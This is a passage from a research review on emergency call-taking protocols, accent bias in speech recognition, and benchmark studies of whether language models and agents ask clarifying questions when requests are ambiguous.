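The averages are geometric means, so a few very long calls raise them less than they would ordinary averages. The recognition times exclude calls in which the call-taker never recognised the arrest.

For callers with limited English, a table of performance benchmarks elsewhere in the paper gives 27% (7 of 26 calls) before the change and 63% (22 of 35) after it, instead of 28% and 69%. The higher percentages match 7 of 25 and 22 of 32, so the researchers seem to have left one call out of the first group and three out of the second. They do not explain why. The rise is large either way. On the table's figures, the odds of guided CPR were 4.6 times as high under the new protocol, but with so few calls the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 13.9.

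Sanko and colleagues think the simpler opening explains the improvement. Call-takers asked fewer questions, skipped any the caller had already answered, and told callers early that help was coming. They also treated a vague answer about whether the patient was conscious or breathing normally as a possible sign of agonal breathing.

Under the old approach, a call-taker who heard "he's sort of breathing" might have kept asking until the caller gave a clear yes or no, which callers with limited English may not be able to give. Under the new protocol, a vague answer was itself a reason to start CPR. This makes sense if starting CPR on someone who does not need it does less harm than failing to start it on someone who does.

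Interpreters probably do not explain the change, because call-takers used the telephone interpreting service about as often in both periods (27% and 31% of these calls). With the new protocol, call-takers still had difficulty identifying the address in about four in ten calls from people with limited English, about the same share as before. They had this difficulty in about one in ten calls from proficient speakers.

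A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new questions from that of other changes between the two periods. The staff had just trained on the new protocol, and the switch was under political scrutiny, so they may have tried harder than usual. The two small groups of calls from people with limited English also differed. For example, someone had seen or heard the arrest happen in 42% of the earlier calls but only 20% of the later ones. The researchers had not planned to test whether these callers would benefit more than proficient speakers. They attribute the greater benefit largely to how rarely callers with limited English had received CPR instructions under the old protocol.

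Among the patients whose callers had limited English, a similar share left hospital alive in both periods (3 of 26 in the first and 4 of 35 in the second). The study was much too small to show whether the faster recognition saved lives.

### Changing a single question

Researchers tested a much smaller change at the Dutch national emergency centre, where call-takers find out where callers are and which service they want, then transfer them to a regional control room. In 120 recorded calls, the researchers found that callers did not see their task the way the call-takers needed them to. The researchers then ran an experiment with more than 2,000 calls, comparing an open question, such as "Who do you want to speak to?", with one that offered a choice of answers, such as "Police, fire brigade or ambulance?"

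When a question offered a choice, callers were significantly more likely to give the kind of answer it asked for. If they answered in some other way, they were also more likely to treat their answer as different from what the call-taker expected, which people commonly do in conversation by hesitating or giving a reason. Callers could tell from the question what the call-taker needed, without an explanation of how the centre worked.

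*Emergency calls* (University of Groningen, 2014) reports that the emergency services changed their protocol partly because of research by Tom Koole, a communication scientist at the university. *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (Van Nispen and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2022), a Dutch member of parliament's questions with the justice minister's answers, describes a protocol that still includes the choice between police, fire brigade and ambulance.

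Offering callers a choice of services suits a centre that mainly transfers calls, but it would be a poor way to find out what is wrong with a patient. Swedish callers were more likely to describe the problem when the call-taker asked what had happened. The results cover how callers answered, not whether help reached them sooner.

A call-taker's opening words matter even when they are not a question. Earlier research at the South African centre found that "Ambulance Services" was the most efficient way to answer, and the centre told its call-takers to use it. In the axe case, the call-taker instead said "One oh seven what is your emergency?" Nattrass and Watermeyer think this sounded like a greeting meant for a fellow operator and may have flustered the caller.

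### Training with real calls

In ordinary role-play, trainees practise with someone pretending to be a caller, who may not behave as real callers do. Elizabeth Stokoe's conversation analytic role-play method (CARM) uses recordings of real conversations instead. The trainer plays a recording, stops it at a difficult moment and asks the trainees what they would say next. The trainees then hear what the speaker actually said and how the other person responded. For example, a trainer could stop the South African call after "lots of" and have the group compare asking "Lots of what?" with asking for the caller's name.

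Nattrass and Watermeyer cite Stokoe's work when they recommend that call-takers study how conversations unfold, but they did not test the method. The evidence for simulation training is stronger. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2021), a review of 32 studies, reported that such training improved the recognition of cardiac arrest. One of the studies behind that conclusion was a randomised trial with 128 dispatchers. The Research Council of Norway says that Norwegian operators now train on a simulator.

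A separate Norwegian pilot trained operators using their own calls. Gerwing, Steen-Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating a training intervention for improving alignment between emergency medical telephone operators*, followed eight operators who took three days of group classes and worked individually with recordings for further hours. The course had no fixed length, and the teachers continued until they thought each operator could use the skills without help.

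To see whether the operators behaved differently, an analyst coded 32 everyday calls, two from before the course and two from after it for each operator. No operator had used the recommended greeting before the course, and all used it afterwards whenever it applied. They thanked or praised callers an average of 1.6 times per call, up from 0.1, and expressed empathy 2.8 times, up from 1.5. The analyst did not know which calls came from before the course, but could easily have guessed from the new greeting.

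Open-ended questions made up 42% of the operators' questions before the course and 46% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The operators also went on agreeing with callers as before, but they had almost never contradicted callers before the course. The coding did not cover repair, so the results do not show whether the operators got better at noticing misunderstandings. The course did not deal with language barriers.

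To find out whether the extra courtesy would slow operators down, Gerwing and colleagues timed 3,034 calls, including calls to eight operators who had asked for the training but not yet received it. The trained operators took an average of 169 seconds to log their first decision before the course and 141 seconds after it. Those still waiting for the training went from 193 seconds to 178 over the same period. The extra courtesy evidently didn't slow the trained operators down, but the timings don't show whether their decisions were right. The centre had also chosen the eight trained operators for their competence and motivation, and less keen staff might gain less.

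### Which questions to leave out

Asking fewer questions does not always help. In *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval*, another Norwegian study, operators used their guideline cards as intended in 64% of cases, and those who followed the guidelines less closely took longer to respond. Difficult calls might explain some of the delay, because they take longer and give operators more reason to depart from the cards. But the 2021 review by Kirby and colleagues also lists poor adherence to protocols as one of the main reasons call-takers miss cardiac arrests. Some call-takers did not ask about breathing at all.

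The Los Angeles call-takers still followed a script, with many of the questions already removed, and had to listen well enough to skip those the caller had answered. This requires knowing which answers could change what happens next and continuing to ask for them even when time is short, which is a different skill from improvising. In the South African call, finding out what had happened was more urgent than getting the phone number.

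When a question is necessary, a call-taker can explain why she is asking it. SOS Alarm tells the public that its operators ask for a phone number so they can call back if the line drops. The South African call-taker asked for the number three times before she got it and never gave a reason. Adding "in case we get cut off" would have taken a second or two. It would also have shown the man that she planned to stay in touch, which matters to a caller who is listening for signs of refusal.

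The evidence for explaining is less direct than the evidence for shortening the protocol. Early reassurance was one of several changes in Los Angeles, and the Norwegian course taught several skills together, so neither study shows what explaining achieves alone. The South African call offers a small example of how explaining can help. After the call-taker had told the man several times that her system could not find the address, he suggested that she search for the golf club under the name his phone's map used.

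## How much more often does speech recognition mishear some accents?

Many voice agents use automatic speech recognition (ASR) to turn a caller's speech into text, which they then pass to a language model. ASR works better for some accents than for others. In recent studies of English, the gap ranged from about 3 percentage points to more than 20, depending heavily on the speakers and the test.

### What one wrong word can do

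Researchers usually measure accuracy by word error rate (WER). They compare the software's transcript with a careful human one and count the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). They then divide the total by N, the number of words the person spoke:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the man in the invented Mill Lane call says, "Send an ambulance to fifteen Mill Lane please," which is eight words.

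| Transcript | Errors | WER | Where the ambulance goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "send the ambulance to fifteen Mill Lane please" | 1 substitution | 12.5% | The right house |
| "send an ambulance to fifty Mill Lane please" | 1 substitution | 12.5% | The wrong house |
| "send an ambulance to fifteen Hill Lane please" | 1 substitution | 12.5% | The wrong street |
| "ambulance fifteen Mill Lane" | 4 deletions | 50% | The right house |

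The transcript with the worst score still has the right address, while two with better scores would lead to help being sent to the wrong place. Inserted words can also push the WER above 100%. If a caller says "yes" and the transcript has "yes he is", the WER is 200%.

Real tests show the same weakness. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) compares 12 speech-to-text models on 480 recordings of the kind of conversation a medic has with a bystander before the ambulance arrives. A model's error rate for a whole conversation did not always match its error rate for the symptoms. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024) found that off-the-shelf software had the most trouble with specialised words, such as "robert" (the code word for the night shift) and digits, which a dispatcher needs more than words like "the".

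### Whether the gap is closing

Koenecke and colleagues (2020) reported that five commercial speech recognition systems had average error rates of 35% for African American speakers and 19% for white speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this result with its own tests.

Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but systems still mishear some accents more often than others. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight English datasets. For each dataset, they measured the gap in error rate between the accent with the highest average rate and standard American or southern British English. Averaged over all the systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

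The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one, which covers British and Irish accents, the gap widened again with the latest releases, and the newest system's gap was back at the average of about 9 points. In the other, even the system that did best with Vietnamese speakers had a gap of 10 points.

Some new systems were far worse than older ones. Meta released MMS in 2023 to cover many more languages. On one set of short sentences, its error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher than that of a version of OpenAI's Whisper, the previous system in the study. No automatic update would have moved users from Whisper to MMS, because they are rival products. But a company that switched to MMS for its range of languages could have made its service almost useless to Nkore speakers, and it might not have noticed because results for standard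 American English worsened much less.

Metzger and colleagues were looking for the worst case, so they chose the accent with the most errors, which made the gap larger than it would be for a typical non-standard accent. With only 16 systems, a modest decline could easily miss statistical significance. One of their comparisons rests on especially little data, because a single recording by one of the researchers represents standard American English in the dataset of unscripted speech.

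Roll and Graham, in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that progress actually makes the disparity worse. They tested ten systems on native and non-native speakers and calculated the gap relative to the native error rate:

relative gap = (non-native WER − native WER) / native WER

By this measure, the gap was 244% for the smallest Whisper model and 504% for a much larger one. The results for the Speech Accent Archive, in which everyone reads the same paragraph, can be read more hopefully.

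| Model | Native WER | Non-native WER | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 | 231% |
| Whisper-medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 | 360% |

The relative gap grew because it is calculated by dividing by the native error rate, which fell almost to zero. The larger model still got far fewer of non-native speakers' words wrong, and that matters more to a caller who needs an ambulance than how well the software understands other people.

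Roll and Graham also found large differences between non-native speakers. In tonal languages such as Mandarin and Vietnamese, pitch distinguishes words. One NVIDIA system had an error rate of about 10% on English spoken by speakers of these languages, compared with 5.5% for speakers of languages that use stress instead. The tonal group had only 21 speakers, and the native English group had five.

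### Vowels, place names and "aye"

Serditova and Tang (2026) looked for the causes of the errors in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, using spontaneous speech from 83 people in the Newcastle area of England. They transcribed it with Rev AI, a commercial system that had beaten three others in an earlier comparison. The average WER was 31.95%, even with the software set to UK English. They then listened to the recordings and classified 3,005 errors that they could link to the dialect.

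Pronunciation accounted for 61% of these errors. Some Newcastle speakers say "like" in a way that resembles other people's "lake", and the transcript had "lake". It also had "backs" for "bikes" and "called" for "coat". Newcastle speakers may also partly replace a "t", "p" or "k" with a catch in the throat, which turned "Saturday" into "Sunday" and "supermarket" into "a market". Such errors are hard to spot because the wrong word is a real word and sometimes a plausible one.

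Another 20% involved vocabulary. The most common of the errors with local words, at 38%, was "aye", meaning yes, which a caller from Newcastle might use to answer "Is he breathing?" The software also got place names wrong, including Sunderland, Gateshead and Newcastle. Many speakers say "me" for "my", and in one case the software transcribed "me father" as "before". A similar error in "me father's collapsed" could leave the patient out of the transcript.

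Serditova and Tang left out errors caused by noise or overlapping talk, and any they could not confidently tie to the dialect. The 61% is a share of dialect errors only, so pronunciation may explain a smaller share of all errors. They found a high error rate in Newcastle, but they had no southern English speakers for comparison, so they could not show how much higher it is than elsewhere. To check their explanation, they measured two vowels in the speech of 12 people. The people who were misheard more often tended to pronounce the vowels less like speakers of standard southern English.

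Scott and colleagues controlled for vocabulary and grammar by having 16 speakers, all from the Pacific Northwest of the United States, read single words in the frame "write ___ today". In 2022 the researchers ran the recordings through four commercial systems.

| System | African American | White | ChicanX (Mexican American) | Yakama (Native American) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
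| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 15% | 23% | 21% |

Everyone read the same kind of list, so the differences must come mainly from how people sounded. The errors often coincided with particular vowels, especially for African American speakers. For example, some people pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, or "pin" and "pen", while others pronounce them differently. Serditova and Tang point out that Koenecke and colleagues had already found a gap when Black and white speakers said identical phrases.

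The choice of system mattered even more than the speaker's group. Amazon's highest error rate was lower than any other company's lowest. But each group had only four speakers, and the companies have changed their software since 2022.

The most likely underlying cause is the training data. Software learns from recordings what each word can sound like, and if few of the speakers pronounce "like" as people do in Newcastle, the software will match that pronunciation more closely to "lake". Developers may not discover the problem because they rarely test for it. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English test sets in the technical reports on the systems they studied, and only 12 took accents into account.

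Further training on accented speech can help. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) describes versions of Whisper trained on regional speech from the UK. These versions correctly transcribed some accented words and place names that the original had got wrong, but they also made some new mistakes.

*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) shows the largest improvement. It tested 19 systems on English in more than 100 African accents. Whisper's large model had a word error rate of 2% on a standard test of American and British audiobooks, 26% on African speakers reading general and medical sentences, and 43% on recordings full of African names. Sahara V2, a system trained on African English, had an error rate of about 12% on both African tests.

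Accent alone did not take Whisper from 2% to 26%, because the African recordings also contain medical terms and names that would be hard in any accent. The researchers work for Intron, which makes Sahara and put together several of the test collections, so Sahara may have benefited from training on similar material.

### From read sentences to emergency calls

The best systems do well on clear recordings of people reading aloud, even when the speakers are not native. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports an average match error rate of about 5.4% for the best system, which is close to human accuracy. Match error rate is similar to WER but cannot go above 100%. Whisper averaged 0.6% for one American speaker, and between 1.6% and 8.2% for ten people whose first language was Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

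Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, found similarly low error rates for non-native accents in English, between 2.2% and 6.8% across seven systems. The same systems had much higher error rates, 18% to 29%, on English-speaking children, who sometimes have to make emergency calls too.

People mishear some speakers too. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared speech recognition systems with native Dutch listeners on speech from Dutch children, older Dutch adults and Flemish speakers. The systems did about as well as the listeners, and in some cases better. The most accurate was a Google system for telephone speech. The University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that current systems also match human listeners in noise, and sometimes surpass them.

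These results differ greatly from those in *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), in which a Dutch system averaged 36% on read speech and 48% on speech to a machine. But the 2021 system did worst with non-native speakers of Dutch, whom Huisman and colleagues did not include. Huisman and colleagues' results are also preliminary, and they found that the conclusions depended partly on which recordings they used. These comparisons measure what a listener catches from a recording, whereas a call-taker who misses a word can ask the caller to repeat it.

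Speech read aloud is easier to transcribe than conversation, in which people hesitate, start again, run words together and talk over each other. A phone line also removes high frequencies that help distinguish consonants such as "s" and "f". Tay and colleagues separated some of these effects by altering recordings of read and conversational English and averaging the results of the seven systems.

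| Recording | WER, read speech | WER, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Landline or internet phone encoding | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Older mobile phone encoding | 5.2% | 22.9% |
| Microphone far from the speaker | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Sound too loud for the microphone | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Noise inserted between stretches of speech | 6.7% | 87.6% |

Phone encoding added at most 6.3 points to the error rate, far less than the difference between reading and conversation. Other features of an emergency call could raise it more. A caller giving CPR may have put the phone on the floor, and a scream can overload a microphone. The researchers inserted noise between stretches of speech because long gaps can lead software to invent words, and the added noise raised the error rate in conversation to 88%.

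People could still understand the recordings. Human listeners had an average error rate of 4.7% on samples from the whole benchmark, which also covers Chinese, Japanese and Korean. People had a much clearer advantage here than in the Dutch study, and the difficulty of the recordings may explain why.

There seem to be no published tests on real emergency calls. The 480 conversations between medics and bystanders are probably the closest substitute. Ashungafac and colleagues included 16 real call-centre recordings, on which Sahara V2 had a word error rate of 13% and every other system had at least 20%. The recordings total less than an hour and are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

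*GigaSpeechBench* (2026) tested newer systems on ordinary recordings with some background noise. On more than ten hours of English speech about medicine, five leading systems had error rates between 13% and 25%. The benchmark excludes recordings made largely unintelligible by severe noise, distortion or constantly overlapping speech, but emergency call-takers have to deal with such calls too.

### How an audit can mislead

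Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, show how the usual way of testing speech recognition can hide problems. They compared six commercial systems on 321 people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and 216 people without it. Their warnings apply equally to tests of accents.

Before calculating an error rate, researchers tidy the transcripts, for instance by removing "um" or repeated words. How much they tidy can change which system scores better. For people with aphasia, Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's system after light tidying, but significantly worse after heavy tidying. In studies of dialect, a strict count can also treat differences of style as mistakes. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* gives different spellings and ways of writing the time as examples. In Newcastle,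 the software often changed "me life" to "my life", which would not matter to a dispatcher.

A group's average error rate can hide much higher rates for some of its members. Mei and colleagues found average error rates of 7% for people without aphasia, 13% for those with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia. The term "non-native speaker" covers at least as wide a range. They also found more errors in recordings with longer pauses or more background noise. Unless a test accounts for pauses and noise, the errors they cause may be mistaken for effects of accent.

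WER also counts invented text no more heavily than other errors. Mei and colleagues cite a recording in which someone mentioned "a fairly serious strain of viral something", and Whisper added that the person took "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". They confirmed 56 cases of invented text in Whisper's transcripts, 53 of them for people with aphasia, and found none from the other five systems. They collected all the transcripts in October 2023, so current versions may behave differently.

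### What reaches the language model

A language model that receives only text cannot tell a correct transcript from a fluent but wrong one. If speech recognition software turns "fifteen Mill Lane" into "fifty Mill Lane", the model receives an ordinary address. A call-taker who half-hears the number knows she is unsure and can ask, but the model has no such reason to ask unless the software also provides a confidence score.

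*Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* points out that Whisper and an NVIDIA system have no label for unintelligible speech. The researchers' own models had one but often used it in the wrong places.

The system may instead fill in missing words by guessing what people usually say. Tay and colleagues cut recordings off in mid-sentence and found that systems sometimes completed the sentences. They warn that this is dangerous when an agent acts on the result, because "delete" and "delete all" are very different commands. In another example, "no I can" became "no I can't".

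The seven systems did even worse on English utterances of fewer than six words, with error rates between 39% and 74%. These rates are high partly because one wrong word in a one-word answer counts as a 100% error rate. But on a separate measure of changed or invented meaning, the rates were still between 20.5% and 38.5%. Emergency protocols rely on questions that invite answers this short.

Even an accurate transcript loses information. Most of the services that Mei and colleagues tested removed "um" and "uh" automatically. All six people with aphasia who were asked preferred the most heavily tidied style of transcript, because it was closest to what they had meant to say. That preference makes sense for a letter or a message, but in an emergency call, a long hesitation before "yes" may be the only hint that the answer is not simple. The text also leaves out the caller's tone of voice and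 background sounds, such as the gasps that call-takers listen for.

### Models that take audio directly

Some newer models take the sound itself as input, so they could in principle use hesitations, tone and background noise. Tay and colleagues note that many benchmarks test how well such models understand and reason about audio. In three studies that compared the models' transcripts with those of specialised speech recognition software, the models had no consistent advantage with accents.

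Microsoft's Phi-4, the only general-purpose model that accepts audio in Roll and Graham's comparison, had the largest gap in error rate between native and non-native speakers. On one collection of non-native speech, its error rate was 25%, while three specialised NVIDIA systems had rates between 9% and 11%. Ashungafac and colleagues found little difference between systems on English read aloud in African accents, with error rates of 25% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe, 26% for Whisper and 27% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On African names, the error rate was 52% for GPT-4o Transcribe and 36% for Microsoft's conventional speech service.

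Results varied just as much in the tests by Tay and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 3.0% on accented English, but the highest rate of the seven systems on short English utterances. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of 7.5% on regional Chinese accents, where every other system had at least 37.9%, but it had the highest rate on accented English. The researchers suggest that it did well in Chinese because its training covered more Chinese speech. If so, the voices in the training data matter more than whether a model takes audio directly.

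The wording of the request can also matter. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten differently worded requests to transcribe the same recordings. In English the results barely changed, but for Chinese children the error rate had a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests, so the individual scores may be out of date.

Transcription scores may also underrate agents that answer speech with speech. Tay and colleagues note that these agents can often converse fluently even when a transcript of the conversation contains errors. But none of the three studies measured whether a model responds to a gasp or a hesitation in the audio it receives. Mistakes by speech-to-speech agents may also be harder to find. If an agent works from a transcript, a supervisor can see "fifty", listen to the recording and work out what went wrong. Tay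 and colleagues therefore recommend research on systems that work directly from the audio and also keep a transcript.

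## Do language models ask when a request is unclear?

Even a perfect transcript can leave a request unclear. Suppose the neighbouring towns of Norton and Weston both have a Mill Lane, and the man in the invented call gives only the street. A language model could ask which town he means, pick one, or cover both in its reply. Researchers have mostly studied this choice with typed requests that have several readings or lack a detail, so their results do not cover mishearing. In these tests, older models almost never asked unless told to. Newer agents ask much more, but they still fail to ask many important questions.

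### Spotting an ambiguous question and answering it anyway

AmbigQA is a public collection of factual questions from Google searches, each labeled as having one meaning or several. "Who played Annie?" has several, because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) took 1,000 of these questions, 575 of them ambiguous, and tested ten models in three ways. First, they had each model answer the questions and checked whether the answers were right. Separately, they explained ambiguity to the model and asked it to judge whether each question was ambiguous. Finally, they had another model record whether each response from the first test contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

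Nine of the ten models correctly labelled more than half of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them. But no model asked for clarification more than 4.9% of the time when answering the same questions. Seven gave an answer over 95% of the time, and the lowest rate was 86%. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Clear questions it asked about |
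|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. The second column of figures makes this less certain for some models. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also said this of 68% of the clear ones, so it could barely tell them apart. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet did better, with gaps of about 24 percentage points. Claude Haiku asked the most clarifying questions, but it asked them no more often for ambiguous questions than for clear ones.

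Su and Cardie repeated the tests with relevant Wikipedia passages attached to each question. The passages generally made answers more accurate but clarifying questions even rarer. Claude Sonnet asked for clarification on 0.3% of ambiguous questions, down from 2.3%, and no model asked more often than before. The share of ambiguous questions that GPT-4o identified as ambiguous also fell, from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, without checking whether it has more than one. Similarly, a voice agent that searched a map and found the Mill Lane in Norton might not check whether there was another Mill Lane.

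The rates of asking are low partly because the researchers told the models to answer. The models date from 2023 to 2025. The paper mostly calls the two Claude models version 3.5, but an appendix table lists them as version 4.5, so it is unclear which versions the researchers tested.

### Would a person have asked?

Rarely asking is a problem only if asking would have been useful, and people don't ask all that often either. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people at the same points in 300 online conversations, in which one person was giving emotional support, teaching English or asking for a charitable donation. For each message that person wrote, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message.

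They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human messages to contain one of these. People giving emotional support asked a clarifying question in 3.05% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. In the English lessons, teachers asked one in 3.77% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 0.57%. When one student said that being leader of her class was like being "the president or mayor", the teacher offered a candidate understanding by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 congratulated her and talked about the responsibility.

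In a later study of real chatbot conversations, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) report that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify. The humans were the chatbots' own users, who clarified in 6% of their turns, compared with 2% for the chatbots. But a user reading a long and possibly mistaken answer has more to clarify than the chatbot does. The researchers also analysed conversations in which a person played the assistant, and those people clarified in only 2% of their turns too. The threefold gap is therefore not good evidence that models ask less than a person would in their place, although the tasks were different and equal rates don't show that people and models both asked at the right moments.

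The chatbots and the people playing assistants differed more clearly in how much they wrote. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the people.

Shaikh and colleagues then turned 1,740 of the users' opening messages into a test called RIFTS. Seven models averaged 23%, worse than the 33% expected from guessing. They correctly asked nothing in 96% of the cases that needed no question, but took the right initiative in only 2% of the others. However, another model labelled which messages needed a question, by predicting how the user would continue. Its predictions were only modestly better than chance, although the researchers kept just the confident ones that had proved correct. One message labelled as needing clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", though a list of common causes would be a reasonable first answer.

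*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom asked for clarification when an expression could refer to more than one thing. Most of the ambiguity seemed deliberate, because it saved words, and the researchers identified only one case in which it caused trouble later. When people did ask, they usually acted first and then checked whether they had done the right thing. That is sensible when a mistake is easy to undo, but a dispatcher cannot send help to one of two Mill Lanes and then check whether it was the right one. In the same study, models designed to reason before answering asked more often than other models.

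### Agents given incomplete tasks

An agent may take dozens of steps before its user sees a result, so a wrong guess at the start can waste all of them. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 500 real reports of software problems. They had GPT-4o shorten the reports until important details were missing, then gave the shortened versions to coding agents. GPT-4o also played the user and answered the agents' questions using the full report.

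The agents almost never asked questions when their instructions didn't mention asking. When the instructions said they could ask about anything unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 still asked no questions on 44% of the shortened reports, and Qwen 3 Coder asked none on any of them. Telling the agents that questions were critical to success reduced Claude's failures to 18%, but Qwen still never asked. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code before asking could look worse than it was.

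In a separate test, the researchers required the models to ask for clarification, and every model solved more problems. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the complete reports. Two older models, Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1, reached only 59% and 54% of theirs.

Newer agents ask more readily. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks in three existing collections to make 285 incomplete versions, and let agents ask a simulated user questions. The table shows how often each agent asked at least one question.

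| Agent | Tasks using many online tools | Office work | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

In 35 of the 100 software tasks, agents didn't need to ask, since earlier trials had shown that they could reliably work out what was missing. Even so, the same agent could ask often in one kind of work and hardly at all in another.

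Answers helped most when agents could not have guessed them. On the tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the incomplete versions without a user to ask and 78% with one, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. It had solved all the original tasks because the researchers selected only tasks it could solve. On software repair, having a user to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79%, having asked in only 11% of its attempts.

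Pu and colleagues observed that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to confidently assume the wrong thing, whereas deleting the phrase could make the gap easier to notice. A caller who says "the church square" may cause the same problem, because the answer sounds complete.

Some gaps in a request appear only once the work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that the agent could not fill by searching or guessing. For example, a request might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only questions that specifically addressed a gap. These are the results for the database tasks, again counting the best of three attempts.

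| Agent | Success with all the details | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |

On the coding tasks, no agent succeeded more than 10% of the time when it had to ask. Missing a single gap in the request makes success impossible, so an agent can ask about most gaps and still fail most tasks. For example, an agent with a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps would find all four in only about 14% of attempts.

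Claude asked about only 11% of the gaps when it could read the written request but not search the database. The South African call-taker in the axe case likewise discovered the problem with the address only when she searched for that address.

Agents that search for information can also keep going when they should ask the user for clarification. In *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), agents including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became less accurate as ambiguities grew subtler and built up over several steps. They increasingly followed plausible but wrong leads without asking.

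More recent models can benefit greatly from answers when their instructions require them to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on real freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, then had to build the software without further help. The study tested two of its nine models with and without this conversation.

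| Agent | No questions allowed | Questions allowed | All requirements given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the performance lost to missing details. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the jobs after asking. Every agent had instructions to clarify important details, so the results measure how much good answers help, but not how often the newest models would ask unprompted.

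There is less evidence from everyday use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's research on its coding agent, Claude Code, which paused to ask a question on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. The comparison doesn't measure how many necessary questions Claude Code failed to ask.

### Too many questions, and vague ones

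Telling a model to ask more can make it ask in the wrong places. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask where necessary, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional support messages, compared with 28% for people. It also began to ask clarifying questions, but its choices of when to ask them matched people's slightly less often than chance would predict. In the software tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Llama 3.1 asked questions on 93% of the reports that were already complete when it was strongly encouraged to ask.

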